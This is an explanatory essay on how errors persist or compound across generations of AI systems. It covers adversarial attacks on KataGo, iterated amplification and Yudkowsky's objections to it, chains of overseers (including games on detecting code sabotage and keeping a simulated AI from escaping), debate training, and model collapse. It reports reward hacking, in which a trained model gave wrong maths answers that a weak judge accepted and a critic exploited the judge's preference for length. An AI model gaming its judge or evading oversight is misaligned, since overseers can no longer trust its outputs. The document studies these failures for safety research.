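|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions for longer | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
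| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search made the December 2023 version harder to beat. The attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*. But Tseng and colleagues found a new weakness in that version, unrelated to rings. Another attacker could get it to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

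In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Yet each new attacker exploited a ring of a slightly different shape. Human players consider the differences minor and find the new shapes no harder to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general danger. Finding new attacks also took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

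In the defence with a new network, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses, which build a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reached top-human level but was still vulnerable. That leaves self-play as a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper network or another design would avoid the problem.

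*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security (2026)* reports a similar back-and-forth in robots. Programs that attacked and defended a driving robot and a humanoid robot improved against each other for eight generations. New attacks defeated older defences, later defences regained ground, and some failures remained despite repeated attempts to fix them. Each robot had only one such run, so it is hard to know how typical these results are.

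### When the learner cannot find the rule

KataGo's failure to generalise from one ring to the next may mean that more tests would not be enough. The children's game of Nim allows a clearer check, because mathematicians know its perfect strategy. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of 1s in every column can always win.

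In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. With seven heaps, its Elo rating against its earlier versions rose for a while and then stalled, but its network remained little better than chance at judging positions or choosing moves. The rating measured success against opponents with the same weakness.

Zhou and Riis then changed one thing at a time on a smaller board with five heaps. When they replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for every position, the program chose the right move about twice as often. When they kept the network but changed the rules so that odd and even counts no longer mattered, it found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. The obstacle in the original game was therefore mostly the network's difficulty telling odd counts from even ones. They had chosen a type of network that can in theory do this,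 so a learner must be able to learn the right answer through training as well as represent it.

The positions a program receives as input can matter too. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* shows that a network given both the previous and current positions can learn Nim, because it can look for a move that restores the balance its opponent has just disturbed. But Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that giving the network several recent positions did not overcome its difficulties in Chomp, a related game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular board.

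Kong and colleagues also tried a stronger outside check, adding training labels from an exact solver, which marks the best moves. Ordinary self-play had not produced a single mistake-free game in 60 attempts on either of two rectangular Chomp boards, or in Connect Four. With the solver's labels, all 60 games were perfect on the larger Chomp board and 34 were perfect on the other. In Connect Four none were, although the program chose the best move more often. Even the program with 60 perfect games was right in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions on the same board. It had learned to win from the start of the game, but was less reliable in positions that its own play rarely reached.

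### Errors that copies share

Self-play removes errors that the opponent exploits and can leave errors that all the copies share. Both sides in AlphaGo Zero's games presumably favoured the weak corner move for a time, but self-play removed it because the search could find better moves and those moves led to better results. KataGo's mistake about rings lasted because the same misjudgement kept one side from detecting the danger and the other from finding the way to exploit it.

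An error also stays removed only while something keeps testing for it. An agent that learns to beat rock can later forget how. In the nine-round defence, KataGo kept its ability to beat earlier attackers, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every previous round. For a lineage of language models, this suggests continuing to use old tests and getting new ones from people or systems that do not share the lineage's history. Attacks written by the previous model may not expose errors that both models miss.

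A network's prior, the probability it gives each move before the search, can keep the search from adequately testing a good move. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, Zhou and Riis's program could win by taking seven counters from the largest heap, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Because the search very rarely tries moves with tiny probabilities, only about nine of its 4.2 million lines began with the winning move. The network correctly estimated that taking eight would leave the program in a bad position, but that did not lead the search to the better move. During training, the program added random noise to these probabilities to make the search try neglected moves, but Zhou and Riis switched the noise off for evaluation.

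In Nim, forcing the program to explore the neglected move would at least produce evidence, but for some beliefs no such experiment exists. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave that observation. If both give every possible observation the same probability, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change, so an agent that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis will still have those odds after a million games.

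The prior behind Pascal's mugging is close to this case. If a stranger fails to deliver a promised reward, that is evidence against that stranger, but it may be almost no evidence against a different stranger who promises a far larger reward in the distant future. A game between copies of the agent could not settle whether that reward exists. An outsider could only argue that the prior is unreasonable, whereas an outsider could expose KataGo's mistake by capturing its stones. The error would therefore persist unless people changed the prior or training happened to alter it. If successors learned mainly from the lineage's own outputs, the prior could even gain influence over their beliefs.

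## Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) resembles AlphaGo Zero's training loop, but it is meant for tasks where no rules determine success, such as acting as someone's personal assistant or planning a city's transport. A person working with several copies of a model replaces AlphaGo Zero's search, and the person's judgement replaces the rules of the game.

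### The cycle

Developers first train a model to do small tasks the way a particular person would. The person then uses several copies of it to do a harder job. One copy might schedule a weekly meeting while another orders lunch and another checks the budget, and the person combines their answers. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy, but it makes better decisions. Christiano calls this step amplification. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the team's answers directly. The new model is nearly as good as the team and much faster, so the person can form a stronger team with copies of it, and the cycle repeats.

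If the starting model is useless and every team has one person and two copies of the latest model, the first trained model imitates one person, the next imitates three people, and the one after that imitates seven. The tenth imitates an organisation of 1,023 people, although no one ever assembles that many people.

IDA is meant to avoid a trade-off between imitation and reinforcement learning. A model that only imitates people is unlikely to do anything very strange, but it can't do much better than they do. Reinforcement learning on results can produce a model far more capable than people, but that model optimises a proxy for what they want. In IDA, the teams become more capable, while each model only has to learn what its overseers already know how to do.

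This works only if training preserves the team's values and teamwork preserves its members' values. People must also be able to solve ever harder problems by delegating. Optimisation errors enter mainly during amplification, when the person splits a problem badly or fails to ask a crucial question. World-model errors can come from the person, whose false beliefs influence every team in the chain, or from a copy's wrong answer. Value errors can enter when the new model learns aims that only resemble the team's. This is more likely if developers reward the model for winning the team's approval instead of training it to imitate the team. Christiano has considered both methods.

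### How teamwork multiplies failures

Suppose a team of model copies needs ten answers, each answer has a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad answer ruins the result. The team then fails 9.6% of the time. If the next model imitates the team perfectly, failures included, a team of its copies fails 63% of the time. While the error rate is small, each round multiplies it by a pass-on factor close to 10. Even a lineage that starts with a failure rate of one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds.

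Real teams may tolerate errors better. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a recursive model finishes a subtask, it discards the intermediate reasoning and keeps the answer. A mistake in that reasoning therefore affects the rest of the work only if it changes the answer. But a wrong answer can still spread, and the risk grows with the number of levels.

In 2016 Christiano proposed a countermeasure called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. The simplest case is a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If each copy errs independently with probability ε, the majority errs with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is 2.8% when ε is 10%. If all three copies have the same flaw, they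 fail on the same questions, and the vote still errs 10% of the time.

The table combines the two steps. In every round, a team needs ten correct answers. In the rows with voting, three independent copies vote on each answer.

| Starting error rate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, no voting | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1%, with voting | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
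| 5%, with voting | 7% | 13% | 39% |

The threshold in this example is about 3.5%. Errors below it shrink every round and errors above it grow, much as in Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. In practice, the error could not keep falling as fast as in the second row, because each distillation adds new errors.

Voting also costs capability, because copies that spend time criticising one another have less time for the problem. Suppose an amplification step raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a reliability step lowers capability by Δ and divides the error rate by R. A lineage can gain in both capability and reliability if

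Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that unit. Suppose amplification adds 6 points of capability and multiplies errors by 10, while each reliability step removes 2 points and divides errors by 4. Cancelling the extra errors then takes about 1.7 reliability steps, which remove 3.3 points and leave a gain of 2.7 per round. If each step removed 4 points, the lineage would lose capability overall. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that real systems could meet this condition.

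The vote can fail in several ways. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, copies that choose at random will rarely agree, and the error rate stays at 1% unless they can recognise each other's good answers. In a long project, accepting one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. A misaligned copy that is much more capable than the others can also sway their votes.

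Shared errors are the greatest difficulty for a lineage. Suppose every copy gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and independent errors bring each copy's total error rate to 10%. A majority vote of three copies lowers the rate to 5.8%, but adding more copies can't lower it below 5%. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, voting makes things worse, because a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that current coding agents do fail together, and that every round of its tests included at least one task that every agent in the pool failed. Better judging can't help when no copy finds a right answer, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that most of the remaining failures in its main coding experiment were of this kind.

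### Inputs that defeat every copy

Christiano proposed a separate step, security amplification, to make it harder to find inputs that reliably make a person or model behave badly, even if nobody knows what those inputs are. The ring of stones that makes KataGo play badly is one such input.

His suggested method, meta-execution, shows each copy only part of the input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Some copies would each see one word and answer questions about it, and other copies would work out the sentence's meaning from those answers. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the copies were likely to produce the phrase themselves, instead of just sending it. The copies could make this harder by behaving partly at random.

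Bad arguments that people find convincing are harder to deal with. Christiano suggested having copies judge a description of the reasoning, such as whether one claim follows from two others, without seeing the whole argument. An argument could still be built to look convincing at every level of description, though he found it hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong. He later said that meta-execution cannot work on its own, but he still thought the basic approach plausible. The approach also removes only weaknesses inherited from the person, not those that training introduces.

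### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a critique of the scheme that included Christiano's replies. He first challenged the assumption that a team of aligned agents is itself aligned. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers messages in the language by following written rules. If one of those answers is a meal order, the person cannot influence what is ordered. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning copies of an agent, each seeing only a fragment of a problem, could carry out a harmful plan that none of them recognises. Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. But he argued that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, so he aimed to build weak agents without those pressures and combine them in ways that add none.

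Yudkowsky also doubted that such agents could achieve much. He imagined copies that each start out knowing arithmetic and learn algebra during a single day of work, and asked how a series of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they would either fail or run an algorithm they did not understand, in which case their good intentions would not control what it did. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far intellectual work can be broken into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

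AlphaGo's success did not reassure Yudkowsky, because the rules of Go supply a score that doesn't depend on the network's judgement. He described a Go network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. Developers could train another network to reach the first one's later conclusions immediately, and repeat this many times. But without finished games to correct them, the later networks could not get past the limits of the first network's judgement. Christiano accepted that IDA can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face.

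The objection most relevant to compounding is about imperfect imitation. Yudkowsky saw great value in exact imitation, because an exact copy of a decent person would be just as decent. He thought this guarantee weakens faster with some kinds of inexactness than with others. A copy that is the same person but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. But if observers simply can't tell the copy from the person, it could have any flaw they can't see. For example, testing whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube would not reveal that it also uses the computer's memory to send phone signals.

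Combining many copies of a model into one system makes small flaws of this second kind more dangerous. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a huge bureaucracy of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages, and an adversary can control its output by corrupting a billion of them. A model could therefore imitate people faithfully in all but one message in a million and still control the system's output. The same number of random errors would mostly reduce the quality of the work, and voting could remove many of them.

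Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said that his approach doesn't depend on it. He expected the copies to make mistakes all the time and wanted to keep lower competence from breaking alignment. He proposed that a smarter overseer, with some access to the model's internal reasoning, examine each action for hidden side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

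Yudkowsky also objected that the imitator might already be a dangerous superintelligence, because imitating a person well enough takes all of that person's abilities. He compared this to Go, where copying a master's style well enough to fool scholars is harder than beating the master. Christiano argued by induction that an amplified team of trusted models can oversee each new model, because it is only a little more capable than the last. Yudkowsky's other objection was to the amount of computation, since he understood the plan to need about a million competing predictors to guard against dishonest ones. Christiano said that this had been only one option and that he had become pessimistic about it. He agreed that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach uncompetitive.

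Christiano's answer is to rely on oversight rather than exact imitation, so an imperfect copy is acceptable if its overseer can find the flaws that matter. How strongly value errors carry over to the next generation therefore depends on how well a slightly weaker or slower system can check a stronger one.

### Early experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model receives a rule that rearranges 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. A simple program took the person's place and split up the questions. To find the position after 40 applications, it queried a copy of the model for the position after 20, then for where 20 more applications would lead from there.

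The models learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues also observed errors passing between levels. The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. On harder questions, the team was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several of the model's answers to be right. These losses did not stop the model from learning, but the set-up excluded most of the errors that worried Yudkowsky. The program always split questions sensibly, and the simplest questions, such as where one application of the rule sends an item, received exact answers, so each chain of reasoning ended in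 an outside check. The experiment shows that small optimisation errors need not overwhelm the loop, but it does not test whether values survive the process.

Later work at OpenAI tested a different part of the problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

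(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and on net half of the supervisor's avoidable error has passed to the student.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. An extra training term that rewarded confident disagreement with the supervisor raised this to nearly 80%. Results were worst for predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to passing on human values. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task, leaving about nine-tenths of the avoidable error.

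The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's errors may be hard for another model to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate because models are trained on so much human writing, so a future model might copy its human supervisors' mistakes more faithfully.

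They also tested chains, in which a small model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained an even larger one. With two intermediate models, the final model did better at chess puzzles than when the smallest model supervised it directly. In preliminary tests, chains helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences. A large gap between supervisor and student had done the most harm in chess, so smaller steps had the most room to help there.

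### What nested oversight achieves

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. They then calculated the chance that every step would succeed in a chain where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

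The best number of steps depends on the game. Suppose the overseer has an 800-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 83% with two steps of 400 points and 88% with five equal steps, but falls to 78% with twenty because there are more opportunities to fail. If the opponent has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best. In the survival argument, the chance of success per handover is fixed, but here developers can raise it, up to a point, by taking smaller steps.

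The table gives the estimates with the best number of steps, for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. A 400-point gap means that people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
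| Backdoor Code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All the rates fall further for stronger final systems. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, so they did not measure whether one failure makes the next more or less likely. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently. The estimates come from early 2025 models in simplified games, but they give little support to the idea that a chain of overseers works by default.

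Debate has since received the most attention. Two models argue before a weaker judge, so the judge only has to follow the arguments, not solve the problem alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether critics can keep up with the model during training. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge, much as an older generation might train a newer one. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that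 earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and it stayed near its peak for much longer than without the critic. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably end with the critic manipulating the judge. The limit worked because the researchers could see this bias, but it also prevents the critic from fully explaining subtle flaws.

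The effect of debate also depends on the kind of judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and AI models judge debates about unfamiliar science and technology, with about half of the judges starting from a false belief. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

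Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method they tried for combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even on larger panels. When the AI judges on a panel were alike, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The reverse happened on panels of different models. Christiano's reliability step needs sound copies to recognise good proposals better than chance, so three copies of one model may be a poor panel for it, even if they do not all start with the same mistake.

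## Training on synthetic data: which errors build up

Language models write a growing part of the text on the web. Developers collect this text and train later models on it, so those models learn the earlier ones' errors. The text doesn't get the kind of check used in iterated distillation and amplification, where a person or a judge examines each generation's work before the next one learns from it.

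In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed what can happen when each model trains on the previous model's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a dataset of the same size by continuing passages from them. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

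"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, the degradation that builds up when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. In the early stage, a model loses rare cases. In the late stage, its outputs have little variety and bear little resemblance to the original data. In the paper's language model experiment, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

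Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three sources of error. The first is finite sampling, because a dataset may contain no examples of a rare case. The second is a limit on what the model can represent. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks, however many examples it gets. The third is imperfect training, which may not find the best available weights.

All three sources leave the successor with a false picture of the data, which is a world-model error. Imperfect training starts as a search failure in the training procedure, not in the model's own choices. If nothing else goes wrong, a limited model class adds error only once, because the second bell curve can match the first exactly. That error persists, whereas finite samples add new error in every generation. None of them is a value error, but value errors can enter when someone chooses which outputs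 to keep.

### Why rare cases go first

Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection are about a rare disease, and each model learns from 100 documents that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of the first 100 mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, a model that reproduces the frequencies it saw will never write about the disease, and later models can't recover the subject from their predecessors' text. A subject covered in 10% of the documents has about a 0.003% chance of disappearing in the same step.

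A lost subject never returns, so every document will eventually be about the same subject. The chance that a particular subject is the one that survives equals its original share. The disease's average share across many lineages therefore stays at 1%, because it takes over completely in one lineage out of 100 and disappears from the other 99.

A bell curve shows the loss of variety more gradually. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable), draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 99/100 on average. After n generations,

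expected variance = 0.99^n × original variance

On average, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. A few lineages in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, so a typical lineage has only about 13% left after 100 generations.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. If the variance rises by 20% in one generation and falls by 20% in the next, only 96% of the original remains, although the two changes average to zero. Larger samples slow the loss, which takes about 100 times as many generations with 10,000 numbers per generation as with 100.

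### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these examples, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, worked out how fast error grows under this rule in linear regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first generation learns its weights from T real examples. It then labels T examples for the next generation, with some random noise of variance σ² in the labels, and the process repeats. The squared error in generation n is

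n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the same setup but trained each generation on the original data and everything that all earlier generations produced. The factor n then becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table uses σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, so the first generation's error is 0.1.

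| What generation n trains on | Error in generation 1 | In generation 10 | In generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | none |
| Only the newest synthetic data, but n times as much | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | none |
| The real data and all synthetic data so far | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

The pass-on factor is 1 in every row because no generation removes the error it inherits, so the rows differ only in how much new error each generation adds. When new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount. When developers keep all the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training data, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore stays bounded, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

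Fresh real data would do more, because they lower the pass-on factor. If 10% of each generation's examples were new and real, the weights would keep about 90% of their inherited deviation and the squared error about 81%. The squared error would then level off at roughly five times what one generation adds. Even then, the models can settle some way from the truth. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that get fresh real data in every round, and finds that truncation, or cutting the generating process short, is enough by itself to move the models progressively away from the real data.

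Dohmatob and colleagues also studied a case without noise, in which each generation has too few examples to determine all the weights. With half as many examples as weights, the first model captures half of the true signal. If later generations see the same inputs, the loss stays at half. If each generation sees new inputs, it captures only half of what the previous model learned, because the new inputs miss different parts of the signal. The loss then reaches 75% after two generations and 99.9% after ten. Shared blind spots make voting among copies useless, but here they keep the loss from growing.

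The experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues broadly match the theory. They trained chains of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. Using larger and larger sets of purely synthetic stories only slowed the rise in error. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model stick to likelier words, sped up the rise. In face-image generators, adding synthetic images to the old ones slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

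GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in these tests. The results therefore show how closely successive models match that first dataset, whether or not it represents the world accurately.

### How likely is collapse?

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some are about average error, some about lost variety or rare cases, and one about extra data becoming less useful. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, took the same graph as evidence that collapse can be avoided, because the error stayed bounded.

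Individual papers also mix up the definitions. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the bell curve's variance vanishes and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts in random steps, not because the variance vanishes. They add that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, error rose at first but then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The terms are still unsettled, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

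Most of the alarming results assume that developers discard all earlier data after each generation. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody trains large models this way, and they expect that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. For the model that simply reproduces frequencies, they calculate that the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of available text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

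But total collapse is the last stage, and models can lose rare cases in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of these, though they can't tell how many or how quickly. Average error can hide the loss. If all cases start with the same error and it becomes ten times as large on 1% of them, the average rises by only 9%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) therefore recommends tracking rare subjects and the variety of phrases as well as average error. It describes collapse as generally irreversible, which is true of a lineage that has only its own outputs to learn from, but developers who have kept the original data can go back to it.

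*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the bounded error in regression, because an error can stop shrinking without growing. It would still be a serious problem for a company that relies on more data to improve each model. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even keeping all the data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

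Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast is about pretraining on web text. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where models may have written most of the examples. But developers also have more control over fine-tuning, because they can check the examples before using them.

### A filter stops the drift and sets its own course

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% on 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate on 60% of problems. But the candidate it rated most likely was no more accurate than its first answer, so its ratings often failed to identify a good answer it had produced.

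A verifier, meaning any person or program that accepts or rejects outputs, can keep errors out of synthetic training data. In one experiment, a new network trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, which had trained on only 200,000 correct ones. When a perfect verifier removed the inaccurate answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect verifier can be enough. For an idealised yes-or-no problem with unlimited synthetic data, Feng and colleagues derive a breakdown point

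p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the share of correct answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. If the generator's error rate is below p*, the new model becomes perfectly accurate. Above p*, it learns the opposite of the truth. The condition comes down to whether more correct answers than wrong ones survive. Suppose a generator is wrong 60% of the time and the verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. Then p* is 67%, and 57% of the surviving answers are correct, which is sufficient. Without a verifier, p* is 50% and the same generator would ruin its successor.

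A weaker model can be a better verifier than a stronger one. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, the summaries most predictable to Llama 2 made better training data than those selected by the stronger Llama 3, which worked about as well as randomly chosen ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 selected examples that were easier to learn from, and that Llama 3's judgements were less closely related to the strengths and weaknesses of Llama 2's writing.

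These tests cover a single round of filtering. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds. In its regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the right weights and accepts any example close enough to what that estimate predicts. Yi, Liu and colleagues prove that, with larger and larger synthetic datasets, successive models converge to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the models converge, but not the estimate they converge to.

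Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate. A model that starts at 6 moves to 8.5, then 9.75, then about 10.4 and 10.7, and gradually approaches 11. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A model that starts at 10.5 gets worse every round. The pass-on factor is 0.5, so the lineage's original error fades, but the verifier's error replaces it. A lineage that scores its own outputs has no outside estimate to move towards, so any bias in its scoring has the same effect as the verifier's error.

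Yi and colleagues tested this on a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic, it scored 21.2 on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones. That was nearly as good as the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had also trained on those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement probably came indirectly from real data. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or even got worse. The strong verifier also seems to have rejected too many unusually shaped digits, so a filter that prevents collapse can still remove rare cases.

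### When people keep what they like

Users of an image generator often choose a picture because they like it, not because it is accurate. Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each generation trains on such choices. Every output x has a reward r(x), and users pick an output with probability proportional to e^r(x). If they choose among very many candidates each time, the probability of x after t generations is proportional to

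p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where p₀(x) is its probability under the first model. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often, and users prefer one by a reward of just 0.1. Its odds grow by a factor of 1.105 in each generation. Its share rises from 50% to 73% after ten generations and 99.3% after 50.

The users' preference stays the same in every round, but its effect on the outputs grows. If the preference differs from what people would want on reflection, the resulting value error grows until it has displaced almost all other outputs. A slight preference for flattering answers could spread in the same way. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of such selection are equivalent to a standard form of training from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the first model has a weight of 1/t, so fifty rounds of mild selection act like one round of very strong selection.

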